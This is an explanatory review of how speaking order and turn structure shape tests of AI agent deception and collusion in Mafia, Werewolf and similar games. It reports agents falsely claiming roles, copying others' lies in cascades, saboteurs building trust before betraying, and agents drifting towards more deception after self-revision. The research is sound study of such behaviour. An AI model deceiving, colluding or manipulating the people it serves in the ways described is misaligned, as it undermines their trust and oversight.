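# How conversation timing and turn structure change what tests of agent deception and collusion measure

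## How tests of agent deception organise a conversation

In tests of agent deception, researchers give AI agents a reason to mislead one another and record what happens. The agents are usually programs built on large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to text, and the setting is often a party game with secret roles. Every test has an interaction format, the set of rules for who may send a message, when, and what they have seen by then. In most of the games, the agents speak in fixed turns or all write at once. Agents in everyday use often work under looser rules, where messages can arrive mid-task and some agents start conversations themselves.

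The amount of deception a test measures may depend on its rules about who speaks when, even if the agents and the game stay the same. If it does, a published figure describes the agents and the format together, and can't be applied to a deployment with a different format. Few experiments have compared formats directly. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) did so with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and found that groups identified their hidden adversaries far better when everyone wrote at once than when they spoke in turn.

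"Deception" covers more than false statements in these tests. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on the game Werewolf, sorts it into four kinds. Omission is withholding a fact that would change how listeners read the situation, and distortion is exaggerating, playing down or reframing something true. Misdirection is drawing attention away from what matters, and fabrication is making something up. A lie rate counts only statements the agent knows to be false, as a share of all its statements or of its chances to lie. A werewolf who says nothing about last night and steers the talk towards a quiet neighbour deceives in the WOLF sense without adding to its lie rate.

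Collusion means that agents coordinate for their own benefit against the interests of those they serve or of third parties. It is tacit when they exchange no messages. The rules of the games permit collusion outright, since the deceivers know one another and choose their victims together. The games can therefore show how well agents collude, but they provide little evidence of whether agents would start colluding unprompted.

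### The rules of Mafia and Werewolf

Mafia and Werewolf are the same game with different themes. At the start, each player secretly receives a role. A small minority, the mafia or the werewolves, know who their partners are, while everyone else knows only their own role. Each night the minority agree on a victim, who leaves the game. The next day the survivors learn who is gone, discuss whom they suspect, and vote one player out. The majority win when they have voted out every member of the minority. The minority win in some versions when they equal the other players left in number, and in others when they outnumber them.

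The game suits experimenters because they know every player's role and can check any claim against it. The ordinary players can judge others only by what they say and how they vote, and the minority cannot survive for long if they tell the truth.

Werewolf usually adds special roles on the majority's side. The Seer learns one player's role each night, the Doctor or guard protects someone, and the Witch has one healing potion and one poison. These roles give honest players secrets too, so concealment doesn't reliably identify a werewolf. A Seer who speaks up becomes an obvious target at night, so Seers tend to wait, which makes other players suspicious. In the games of Agarwal and colleagues, the other players' average suspicion of the Seer fell from 57.2% before it revealed its findings to 48.5% afterwards.

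The rules of these games differ considerably. WOLF has eight players, two of them werewolves, and requires a majority vote to eliminate anyone during the day. Foaster's Werewolf benchmark, which set seven models including GPT-5 against one another, has six players, also with two werewolves, and the players elect a mayor who breaks ties. Huang and Xiao's Mafia has no special roles in its main experiments, removes whoever gets the most votes, and makes public the full record of who voted for whom. Two werewolves have an easier task among six players than among eight, so comparing win rates across versions reveals little, even before accounting for speaking order.

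### Five formats

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, ran an early language-model version of Werewolf. The program called on seven agents, all running gpt-3.5-turbo, to speak one at a time in a random order. Because the model could not take in the whole history, each agent worked from the latest fifteen messages, older ones that seemed informative, and its own summary. This is sequential turn-taking, in which each agent speaks after seeing the earlier statements of the round, or as much of them as its memory holds. Foaster's benchmark also uses sequential turns, but each day has three rounds, and in each round a player may speak once or pass. Before speaking, a player declares whether it means to attack, defend or analyse, and defenders go first.

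In simultaneous broadcast, all agents write their statements before seeing anyone else's, and the statements then appear together. Huang and Xiao use this as one of their conditions, along with speaking in turn around a circle and a silent game in which players only vote. Voting is simultaneous in every condition, so the conditions differ only in whether and how players talk.

Bidding lets the agents influence the speaking order. Before each turn, they state how much they want to speak, and the bids help decide who does. Werewolf Arena, a 2024 system by Suma Bailis and colleagues, introduced the method to language-model Werewolf. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists it as the example of bidding in such games. In WOLF, players bid a whole number from 0 to 10.

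An asynchronous chat has no turns, so each agent decides at any moment whether to send a message. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, put one agent, running the small model Llama 3.1 8B, into online Mafia games with human players. Their program repeatedly prompted the agent to choose between waiting and sending, then delayed each message by about a second per word to imitate typing. The agent's message stayed the same whatever the humans wrote during the delay, so a human's statement could make the reply pointless before it appeared.

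In an interruptible conversation, a listener can stop a speaker before the message is complete, as with voice assistants. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that listen, think and speak at the same time and pause when the user breaks in. The games described so far don't allow interruption, so every statement arrives whole.

| Format | What an agent has seen when it speaks | Can it stay silent? | Can others cut it off? |
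|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential turns | All earlier statements of the round | Usually not; some tests allow a pass | No |
| Simultaneous broadcast | Earlier rounds only | Usually not | No |
| Bidding for the floor | Everything said before its turn | In part: a low bid puts off its turn | No |
| Asynchronous chat | What had arrived when it began to write | Yes | No |
| Interruptible conversation | Everything so far, including half-finished speech | Yes | Yes |

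Turn structure affects whether and when an accused player can reply. Suppose a villager names a werewolf. With sequential turns, the werewolf can answer if its turn is still to come, but must stay silent if it has already spoken. Under Foaster's rules, defenders speak first, which favours a quick answer. In Huang and Xiao's broadcast condition, each player makes one statement a day and then votes, so nobody can reply to an accusation before the vote. A model that is equally ready to lie in all three cases will still produce different transcripts.

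Partners in deception also depend on the order in which players speak. In one game that Foaster describes, the real Seer had correctly exposed a werewolf called Bob, played by Grok 4. Bob replied that he was the true Seer and had found his accuser to be a werewolf. His partner Hugo vouched for him, and the one remaining villager voted with them. Bob was responding to a statement he had just read, and Hugo was responding to Bob. If they had all written at the same time, Bob and Hugo would have had to plan this the night before, without knowing what the Seer would say. This follows from the rules; Foaster did not replay the game in another format.

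### How deployed agents exchange messages

Programming assistants show the variety best, because their makers document message handling in detail. *Interactive mode*, part of Anthropic's manual for its programming agent Claude Code, explains that a user can type while the agent is working. The software queues the message and passes it to the model as soon as the running tool calls (steps such as running a command or reading a file) finish, so the model reads it within the same turn. The user can also press Esc to stop the turn, or press another key to send the queued messages immediately. Sending them immediately cuts off any reply the model is writing, but work that can move to the background keeps running.

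OpenAI offers something similar to developers who use its GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, new instructions can end a response early, with the status "incomplete" and the reason "steered". The server first finishes the current output item. Tools that have already started keep running, and text already sent does not change. GPT-5.6 and earlier models do not support this. According to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, users can add a message to the active turn, which is the default, or save it for the next turn. GitHub's command-line Copilot has no such queue and treats anything users type during a task as steering.

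Agents can also write to each other. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes a feature that lets an agent decide on its own to warn another session, for instance after a change that affects the other's work. The receiver reads the message between tool calls, or starts a new turn to read it if idle. An agent can therefore interrupt another's plans but cannot stop an action in progress, which Anthropic leaves to the user. The receiver gets the text and normally the sender's name and a reply address, but never the sender's conversation history or files.

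Claude Code can also run a team of agents in parallel, each with its own mailbox. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* notes that an agent must send a separate message to each recipient to reach everyone. Two teammates may read the same announcement at different points in their work, and the mailbox system doesn't make the sender tell both the same thing. In Mafia games, daytime statements are public, so it is much harder for a player to hide that it told two neighbours contradictory things.

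Some assistants also start conversations with people. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced, "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." The Pulse feature researches topics unprompted and delivers updates. The personal assistants in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) take on continuing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks.

Strict turns are still common. In Claude Code, ordinary subagents mostly do a piece of work and return a result to the agent that started them, although named subagents can message each other. Agent teams are experimental and off by default, and agents that run without a user at the keyboard do not form them. In the programming tool Cursor, queued messages wait until the agent's turn ends unless the user chooses to send them immediately, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor's queued message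 doesn't work well with Codex models*. Yakushev and colleagues point out that most language-model agents still follow an underlying cycle in which they read, think, and then reply or call a tool.

Much of the asynchrony in these products therefore comes from the software around the model. Messages arrive at any time, but the model reads them only at the next gap. Of the games above, the chat of Eckhaus and colleagues is closest to this, because their agent also read new messages only when the program next called it. A test with fixed turns is a reasonable approximation of a subagent that reports to its caller, but a poor one of a team whose members write to each other while they work.

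### What a test records

A test can record how often agents lie, how often their lies succeed, and how well others detect them. Published results often confuse these three measures or give only a win rate, which depends on all three and on both sides' other skills.

To measure how often agents deceive, Agarwal and colleagues have each speaker privately mark its own statement as honest or deceptive. Their abstract gives a rate of 31% for werewolves, but their results table counts 56 of 74 werewolf statements as deceptive, about 76%. The table also counts 107 of 150 villager statements as deceptive, about 71%. If the table is right, the self-assessment barely separates liars from villagers who hedge or hold something back.

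The amount of deception a test counts also depends on the other players. Xu and colleagues gave advice drawn from past games only to the villagers' side and left the werewolves unchanged, but the number of what they call camouflage behaviours changed among the werewolves too. A conversation's format could have a similar effect by changing what the honest players say, and therefore what a liar has to answer.

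Whether a deception succeeds depends on what the listeners do next. Foaster's researchers can compare players' stated voting intentions before and after each daytime message, which links a shift in votes to a particular speech. A lie can fail without being detected because nobody was paying attention, and a werewolf whom half the players distrust still survives if the votes are split among several players.

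Detection accuracy is how often other players, or an outside judge, correctly identify the deceivers; WOLF applies the idea to single statements. This measure also needs a baseline. When players in WOLF flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 71 to 73% of the time, but a judge who flagged statements at random would be right about that often, because speakers had marked 69.4% of all statements as deceptive. A model can also be good at deceiving but poor at detecting deception. In *The Traitors*, a simulation based on a similar game, Curvo (2025) found that GPT-4o deceived better than the other models tested but was unusually likely to believe others' falsehoods. This evidence is tentative because each model had only ten runs.

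The three quantities are separate, so a format can change one without changing the others. Suppose an agent has to speak ten times and lies in four of its statements, a lie rate of 40%. If it is then allowed to pass, and skips five turns when it has nothing to hide, it tells the same four lies in five statements. Its lie rate per statement doubles to 80%, but its rate per chance to lie is still 40%, and its honesty and success may be unchanged.

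A format can also make lies harder to detect without changing how often agents lie. A werewolf may claim to be a villager under every format, but one who speaks sixth can borrow the wording of the five villagers before it, which leaves listeners with one less clue. Similarly, in Huang and Xiao's games, landslide votes, in which at least three-quarters of the ballots fell on one player, were about as common with turns as with broadcast, but with turns they targeted a mafia member little more often than chance.

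## An experiment that changed only how agents take turns

Huang and Xiao studied when talking helps a group find its hidden adversaries. They had groups of 8 to 100 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play Mafia and analysed 7,416 games, which took 1.9 million model calls. Only the daytime format differed, with agents broadcasting, taking turns or staying silent.

### One deal of roles, played under each format

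A group can do well at Mafia because it reasons well or because it got lucky with the roles. To separate the two, Huang and Xiao reused their castings, the lists of which seats hold the mafia. If a broadcast group and a turn-taking group start from the same casting, the roles can't explain a difference between them. Results can still vary by chance because the model can write different text from the same prompt, so they compared many games.

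The agents also learned between games. After each game, every agent rewrote a private page of strategy notes, which an agent in the next game inherited. Huang and Xiao call each game a generation and the series a chain. Some chains ran for sixty generations. The model stayed fixed, so only the notes carried experience from one game to the next. The agents replaced about 89% of the wording at each rewrite, and where they could talk, the notes grew from about 420 words to 897. Most of the notes dealt with things any player could observe, and 88.9% of about 94,000 pages mentioned tracking votes.

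For most group sizes, Huang and Xiao repeated the whole exercise several times from scratch, and they call each repetition a family. Families matter for judging the results because an odd habit that enters one chain of notes can persist for dozens of games.

### Measuring against a blind vote

A win rate also depends on the number of liars, so Huang and Xiao compare every group with a reference game in which nobody learns anything and each day's vote removes a player at random. Migdał (2010) calculated the exact win probabilities for this game in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*.

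The calculation is short. Call the number of players n and the number of mafia m. A random vote hits a mafia member with probability m/n, and the following night the mafia kill one citizen, so each full day and night removes two players. The mafia's chance of winning, w(n, m), then follows from the chances in the smaller games that can come next:

w(n, m) = ((n − m)/n) · w(n − 2, m) + (m/n) · w(n − 2, m − 1)

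The first term covers a vote that eliminates a citizen, and the second covers a vote that eliminates a mafia member. The mafia's chance of winning is 0 once no mafia remain and 1 once they outnumber the citizens, and every other value is calculated from those two. For large groups, w is roughly proportional to m/√n, so even a small minority is dangerous. Among a hundred players, six or seven mafia win about half the time.

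Adding citizens can, counterintuitively, help the mafia. A lone mafia member among four players wins 37.5% of blind games. With five more citizens, the chance rises to 40.6% because the total number of players changes from even to odd. Without exact win rates for blind play as a reference, an experimenter could easily mistake this effect for a change in the players' skill.

Migdał also gives a reason for modelling votes as random. If behaviour gives nothing away, the mafia can always act exactly as citizens do, so the citizens can do no better than chance. While they are the majority, the citizens can force a random choice by adding up numbers that they all announce at the same time. Real conversation does give things away, so a group that does better than random voting has found clues, and one that does worse has been misled.

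Huang and Xiao express the distance from the blind game as a single number, the tilt, written θ (theta). If q is the probability that the day's vote removes a mafia member, then

logit(q) = logit(m/n) + θ

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding θ to the logit multiplies the odds by e^θ. A tilt of zero means the group does as well as a lottery, and a negative tilt means it does worse.

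With 5 mafia among 46 players, a blind vote hits one of them 10.9% of the time, which is odds of 5 to 41, or about 0.122. A tilt of +0.62 multiplies the odds by 1.86, to 0.227, which is a probability of about 18.5%. A tilt of −0.62 would lower the probability to about 6.2%. Late in the game, with 2 mafia left among 6 players, the same +0.62 raises the chance from 33.3% to about 48%. A single tilt value can therefore describe a group's edge as the share of mafia changes, which a fixed number of percentage points could not do.

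A small edge on each vote adds up over a game. Suppose 3 of 16 players are mafia, and the mafia win as soon as they equal the citizens in number. By the equation above, citizens win about 17% of blind games and about 77% of games with a tilt of +1.36 on every vote. The ending rule also has a large effect. If the mafia had to outnumber the citizens to win, citizens would win 42% of blind games.

The tilt is sometimes a poor summary because it is based on the same edge from the first day to the last. In the turn-taking games with 46 players, citizens won 12 percentage points more often than their tilt predicts. In some larger games, the players were much better at finding mafia near the end than earlier, which a single value of θ can't represent.

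### What talking was worth

Broadcast beat silence in all nine combinations of group size and mafia number that Huang and Xiao tested, from 8 players to 46. With 5 mafia among 46 players, the gap was +0.62. If the silent groups had voted exactly at the blind rate, this gap would equal the rise from 10.9% to 18.5% in the example. Broadcast also came out ahead in all 23 families, and the uncertainty interval excluded zero in 18 of them. The nine comparisons hold after two standard corrections for multiple testing, although the one with 2 mafia among 8 players becomes borderline under the stricter correction.

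Most of this advantage disappeared when the agents took turns. Turn-taking did worse than broadcast in seven of the nine combinations and better than silence in only three. In the other six, agents who spoke one after another were not clearly better at finding the mafia than agents who were forbidden to speak.

The individual ballots show the same pattern. Under broadcast, citizens voted for mafia members more often than chance in all nine combinations. Their accuracy was near chance under silence and below chance under turns, clearly so in four of the nine. A developer who ran only the turn-taking version would therefore underestimate how well these agents can identify mafia members.

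Even without turns, more talk doesn't always help. In some of the larger broadcast games, Huang and Xiao limited how many statements each agent read per day. With 70 players, 6 of them mafia, agents who read eight statements a day were worse at identifying the mafia than silent agents. The value of talk over silence was lower at 70 players than at 46, by 0.70 in tilt when agents read eight statements a day (interval 0.24 to 1.15) and by 0.69 when they read twelve (0.08 to 1.27).

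The shortfall was greatest in the first ten days, when the transcripts were still short, which suggests that the amount of text the agents had to read did not cause it. At 100 players, the amount of text did become a hard limit. In a game where each agent read twenty statements a day, one survivor's record exceeded the model's memory of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by day 38. The results for 70 players deserve less weight than those for smaller groups, because each condition at that size comes from a single family.

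### Where the votes went under turns

Turn-taking did not make players vote together against one suspect more often. Landslide votes occurred on 13.8% of days under turns and 13.3% under broadcast. The day's most accused player received 48% of votes under turns and 47% under broadcast.

These landslides hit mafia members more often under broadcast than under turns. The player voted out was a mafia member 2.53 times as often as expected by chance under broadcast, but only 1.08 times as often under turns. With 5 mafia among 46 players, those multiples would mean that about 27% of landslides hit a mafia member under broadcast and about 12% under turns. Agreement among the players was good evidence of guilt under broadcast but almost worthless as evidence under turns. Landslides account for only about two-fifths of the accuracy lost under turn-taking. Votes on ordinary days were also less accurate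 under turns, hitting mafia at 0.82 times the chance rate, compared with 1.06 times under broadcast.

When a turn-taking day opened with an accusation, 84% of later statements named the accused player, versus 62% on comparable broadcast days. Yet a smaller share of ballots followed the accusation (34% versus 43%), and the group removed the accused less often (38% versus 53%). Later speakers repeated the topic without being persuaded of the charge, so researchers who judge influence by reading the transcript would overestimate how far the opening accusation moved the vote.

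When players spoke in turns, 49% of later statements named the first speaker, and the group voted that player out at 1.66 times the rate expected if position made no difference (interval 1.58 to 1.73). In a group of 16, this would raise the first speaker's risk of being voted out on the first day from 6.3% to about 10.4%.

Huang and Xiao checked whether the danger of speaking first could come from how their program orders its list of players. In broadcast games the program also drew an order, but nobody spoke in that order. The player drawn first faced 1.00 times the expected risk, so the danger under turns comes from being heard first, not from how the program orders its list.

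Most first speakers are citizens because most players are, so when players vote out the first speaker, they mostly remove honest players. The added risk from speaking first was also higher for citizens (1.72) than for mafia members (1.25). This probably explains part of the low accuracy when agents took turns, but Huang and Xiao did not test it, for example by hiding who had spoken first.

### Copied lies

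The format also changed how often the mafia lied. The simplest lie in this game is "I am a citizen".

In the agents' first games, before any notes existed, citizens playing by broadcast opened with an explicit claim to be citizens in 91% of 351 statements. Mafia members made the same claim, falsely, only 30% of the time. Nobody had told the citizens to identify themselves, but nearly all of them did, so keeping quiet about one's role became suspicious. The missing claim explains about 40% of the difference in how players voted on the two sides, so they were using other clues as well.

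When agents take turns, a mafia member who speaks late can read other players' role claims before writing. Mafia members who had seen no earlier claim lied about their role 2% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen three. The clue that exposed them under broadcast mostly disappeared, and this affected the first-day votes.

| First-day votes that removed a mafia member | Broadcast | Turns | Silence |
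|---|---|---|---|
| First games of the chains | 13 of 23 (4.3 expected by chance) | 1 of 23 (4.3 expected) | 7 of 25 (4.5 expected) |
| 40 new castings without notes | 3.2 times chance | 4 of 40 (7.5 expected) | No different from chance |

The broadcast result is far outside what luck would produce. The results for turns look worse than chance, but luck alone would produce a result like 1 hit in 23 games about 10% of the time. The second row shows the same pattern in a repeat of the test with fresh deals.

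The same imitation occurred in the later games. Once someone had claimed to be a citizen, the probability that a later speaker would make the same claim rose from 0.5% to 41% among citizens, and from 0.03% to 24% among the mafia. On the first day, mafia members speaking from a later position falsely claimed to be citizens 221 times, and 220 of those claims followed somebody else's. Huang and Xiao describe these statements as an informational cascade, the economists' term for a run of people who follow earlier speakers and stop adding information of their own.

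The model thus has no single lie rate in this game. With the same roles and no notes, the share of mafia members who lied about their role was 2%, 30% or 39%, depending on the format and on what they had heard. The 2% comes from mafia members who took turns and had heard no role claims that day. Those writing under broadcast had also heard none, but lied far more often. A possible reason is that some of the turn-takers had listened to several players who said nothing about their roles, and copied that too. If so, the agents are doing what earlier speakers did, and a low lie rate under turns is weak evidence of honesty.

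The lie also worked poorly for those who told it outside such a run. Across all the broadcast games, mafia members claimed to be citizens in 60 of 27,972 statements (0.21%), compared with 2.77% for real citizens. Mafia members who made the claim were voted out the same day about 1.8 times as often as expected, though with so few cases the interval (1.01 to 2.68) barely excludes no effect.

Mafia members relied mainly on restraint. They accused others less than a third as often as citizens did, and they protected their partners. In the silent games, only 0.61% of their votes went to a fellow mafia member, compared with the 16.1% expected from random voting. Counting false statements would miss almost all of this behavior.

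In another variant with 26 players, one citizen was a detective who privately learned one player's true role each night. No mafia member in 120 such games falsely claimed to be the detective. In Foaster's benchmark, Grok 4 made the equivalent false claim when it played the werewolf Bob and posed as the Seer. The difference might come from the model, the format or the other rules, and neither experiment can separate their effects.

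### How experience removed the honest signal

Under broadcast, citizens' claims had fallen from 91% to 21% by the second and third generations, and they later settled at 13%. The drop came at the second generation in 21 of the 23 chains. Mafia claims fell to 0.6% or less and stayed there.

The rare claims that remained were nearly always true, since only 4 of 935 came from mafia members. But once 87% of citizens no longer made the claim, players could infer almost nothing about someone who didn't make it. The first day's vote had hit mafia at three times the chance rate, but this fell to 1.7 times and then to 1.2 times. The rate fell because honest players had stopped making the claim that distinguished them, not because the mafia had found a better lie.

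This may be partly because honesty was dangerous for them. Citizens who declared their role under broadcast died at night 1.37 times as often as expected. In 30 of 31 experimental conditions across the formats, citizens who voted for a mafia member during the day were also more likely to die that night. Detectives who went public fared worst, with the mafia killing 40 of 46 the following night. This helps explain why having a detective raised the citizens' share of wins only from 60.8% to 65.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Under broadcast, the share of notes containing the lesson that analysts get killed rose from 27.8% to 73.3%.

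Huang and Xiao then tested whether the notes caused the change. They played 40 castings, each with 3 mafia among 16 players, by broadcast, once with blank notes and once with each of six sets of notes from the sixtieth generation. With blank notes, 95% of citizens claimed their role, the tilt was +1.36 (interval 0.90 to 1.90), and the citizens won 31 of 40 games. With the other six sets, only 2% to 24% of citizens claimed their role. Compared with blank notes, the tilt was 1.37 lower with notes from broadcast chains (interval 0.83 to 1.97) and 1.25 lower with notes from silent chains (0.73 to 1.85).

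Sixty games of accumulated advice had made the players worse at finding the mafia. They also did worse after the first day, so the lost claims cannot fully explain this. One set of notes, a partial exception, gave the players a substitute clue based on talk of a "framework", and their first votes hit mafia at 3.73 times the chance rate.

It is unclear how the notes do this. Only 9 of 56 chains recorded the insight about claims early on, and half of those that ever recorded it did so in the nineteenth generation or later. Yet in the second generation, even citizens whose notes did not mention claims made them only 18.8% of the time. Perhaps any page of strategic advice in the prompt makes the model more guarded. The content also matters, because notes that recommended claiming raised the rate to 79%.

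Learning can push deceivers in the opposite direction, towards more lying. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for a client's contract in 50 invented scenarios, with their real abilities hidden from the client. After a session, the agents reflected and rewrote their own instructions. They drifted towards more deception even without any push to lie. When permitted to deceive, Qwen3-Max-Preview, one of the six models, won 12% of contracts before the revision and 56% after it, and it made false claims more often. In Mafia, by contrast, the citizens learned to hold back the truth.

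A format's effect therefore depends on when the researcher measures it. Broadcast is so effective in first games partly because of a habit that experienced agents drop. On the 40 castings, the advantage of broadcast over silence was larger with blank notes (+1.14) than with old ones. In the chains with 5 mafia among 16 players, citizens won 9 of the first 15 broadcast games (60%) but only 26% over the whole run. Lineages in that setting also gained more practice as mafia, so the decline may partly reflect mafia getting better at deceiving.

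An agent that starts every task afresh resembles the first generation, while an assistant that keeps a memory file for months resembles the later ones. To predict how either will behave, researchers need to compare the formats at the same stage of experience. Longer training doesn't guarantee a stable answer, since the notes in these chains kept changing for sixty generations and the results showed no steady trend. The families also diverged, at least under broadcast, so one long chain is a poor substitute for several shorter ones.

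### Other models, other formats

Every player in these games was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with extended thinking switched off. Extended thinking is an optional mode in which the model works on a problem for longer before answering, and it is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. The model was also well behind the best models by the time of the experiment. Epoch AI's database page *Claude Haiku 4.5* dates the model's release to October 2025 and ranks it 109th of 240 models, about 30 points below the leader on an index that combines many benchmarks.

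Models differ enough in this game that a format that helps one might do nothing for another. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) tested ten models in a four-player version of Mafia, in which a villager has to decide between a truthful detective and a lying mafia member. Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, did so 50.6% of the time, which is about chance.

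Models that reason before answering may also copy other agents less. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents recommended songs one after another, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. When agents saw the counts, the non-reasoning models moved 2.4 times as far from their independent choices as the reasoning models did, and 3.2 times as far when the songs were also listed in order of popularity.

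Claude Haiku 4.5, also run without reasoning, stayed closer to its independent choices than most of the non-reasoning group. Even so, the first thirty Haiku agents' picks predicted the later picks better than the songs' own appeal did. The damage that turn-taking did in the Mafia games might be smaller with stronger models, but this is a guess, because the song task had no liars and no conversation.

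More thinking may help the deceivers too. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play Avalon, a hidden-role game in which a few players secretly sabotage group missions. At medium or high reasoning effort, saboteurs let early missions succeed to build trust in 9 of 12 games. At low effort, they did so in none of the 6 games in the same series and in 27 of 76 other games. The samples are small, but the results suggest that saboteurs who reason more are more likely to plan a deception over several rounds. Mafia members who plan this way might prepare their claim to be citizens in advance, and would then gain less from speaking late.

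The evidence inside the experiment also varies in strength. Huang and Xiao assigned the format, so the format caused the differences in tilt, at least for this model and this game. They did not assign who claimed a role or who voted for whom, so the figures on accusations, copied claims and night killings in the recorded games are correlational, as is the explanation of why turns do badly. Huang and Xiao planned experiments that could have tested that explanation by altering the nights, the ballots or the recorded history, but did not run them. They fixed their hypotheses in advance for the limits on reading, the detective and the largest groups, but their analyses of learning and behaviour were exploratory.

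A defect in the agents' memory also affected some games, including 7 of the 20 generations of silent 46-player games used as the comparison for the 70-player result. Excluding those 7 generations made the drop in the value of talk larger, so the defect does not explain that finding. Another result is less certain. Under broadcast, a generation that found the mafia well tended to be followed by another that did, but this pattern did not appear in the six chains without the defect. Those chains also had the smallest groups, so the defect may have produced the pattern, or the pattern may appear only in larger groups.

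None of the formats let an agent wait, choose when to write or interrupt someone else. Eckhaus and colleagues had an agent play Mafia in a chat without turns, but they did not run the same games with turns for comparison. In the games here, a mafia member heard three claims before speaking only if the turn order allowed it. In an open chat, it could wait until enough citizens had spoken, and the copying suggests looking for this behavior.

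## Speaking order in other agent tests and in human groups

Speaking order also changes results in tests other than Huang and Xiao's. The first speaker has the most influence in some of these tests, and the last speaker does in others.

### First speakers give away more

In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), AI assistants arrange meetings for the people they represent. Each game has five assistants, each with a private calendar of 16 slots. Five meetings arrive one after another, with three participants each. The participants take turns sending messages, then each books a slot separately, and the meeting succeeds only if all three book the same one. Moving an existing appointment carries a penalty, which is the same for every appointment in half of the 90 tasks and varies in the other half.

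Zou and colleagues measured leaked information by asking each agent after every meeting how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed. For each slot, the agent answered on a scale from −3 (much less likely to be occupied) to +3 (much more likely). A three-point move towards the truth counted as one leaked slot, a smaller move as a fraction, and a move away from the truth as zero. They then subtracted a fixed allowance for ordinary communication.

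The agent that spoke first leaked more slots per meeting (4.71) than the other participants (3.78). The gap was 1.03 slots when all errands cost the same to move and 0.82 when costs varied. The researchers detected no difference in excess cost, meaning an agent's cost beyond its share of the best possible schedule's cost.

| Model | Extra slots leaked when speaking first | Adjusted p-value for leakage | Difference in excess cost (none significant) |
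|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.30 | below 0.001 | +0.07 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1.22 | below 0.001 | +0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.10 | below 0.001 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.006 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.72 | below 0.001 | +1.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.69 | 0.033 | −0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.058 | −0.46 |

The cost result is weak evidence that position doesn't affect cost. One model had a gap of 1.31, which is large relative to the average excess cost of about 1.85 but could still be due to chance.

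The leakage result is statistically strong, but it depends on listeners' reports of their own beliefs. In the 90 games that Zou and colleagues audited, only 52.8% of the reported changes in belief moved towards the truth. Changes away from the truth count as zero, so even random guessing adds to the total. If listeners revised more of their beliefs about whoever spoke first, that agent's leakage score would rise even if it had revealed nothing extra. When a separate model read the same messages, measured leakage was about two and a half times as high overall, so the size of the first-speaker gap is uncertain too.

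CalBench assumes that agents report truthfully, and the leakage it measures is disclosure rather than deception. For example, an assistant leaks a slot when it truthfully says its Tuesday is free. The result still matters for tests of concealment, because an agent that has to hide something tries to limit this kind of leakage. The first speaker often has to propose or rule out slots before it knows how much the others will reveal, so two equally discreet agents could get different scores because one spoke first more often.

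Low leakage isn't necessarily a good sign either. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints less often than the other models (6.3% versus 29.2%), and when costs varied, its burden differed the most from its teammates'. This resembles what Agarwal and colleagues call omission, although nothing suggests that it was meant to mislead.

### The first word and the last word

In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games with nine models and five modes of play. Three of the four players receive the same word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. When the speaking order was randomised, speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points (interval 0.55 to 1.64). This effect is small compared with the range of impostor win rates, from 27.8% to 69.0%. The copied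 claims in Mafia would suggest the opposite effect, since an impostor who speaks late has heard more descriptions to imitate.

Order had a much larger effect in Costa and Vicente's four-player Mafia game. Players speak in random order, and the detective and the mafia member compete for one villager's vote. Over 14,000 games, the mafia won 41.5% of the time when the mafia member spoke last, 36.4% when the villager did and 28.3% when the detective did.

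Speaking last helped the detective slightly more than the mafia member (7.1 points above its average, compared with 6.0 for the mafia member). Speaking last therefore seems to make any speaker more persuasive, honest or not, perhaps because nobody can reply before the vote. A researcher who always let the mafia member speak last would overestimate how well the model deceives.

In debates the first speaker can have the advantage. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), three agents answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds, then took a majority vote. Two agents were copies of a weaker model and the third was a stronger one. When the two sides started with different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy was also lower when the stronger agent spoke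 last, at 66.4% compared with 68.8% when it spoke first. The same pattern held on average across ten pairs of models and four sets of questions.

Part of this may come from being outnumbered, since a strong agent that speaks last faces two others, and the second has already read what the first wrote. Xu, Hooi and Qiao also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which agents wrote their opinions independently and only the position in the text changed. Later opinions had more influence. Both results can be true if readers give more weight to what they read last, while an early statement changes what later speakers write. In the four-player Mafia, the detective and the mafia member already know the truth, so an early statement can sway only the villager. This would explain why speaking last has more influence in that game, but nobody has tested it.

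Longer discussions may weaken the effect of speaking order. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic debater. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three debaters leaned right in the early rounds if the Republican opened, and left if the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. The effect has no time to fade in a game where players make one statement each and then vote immediately.

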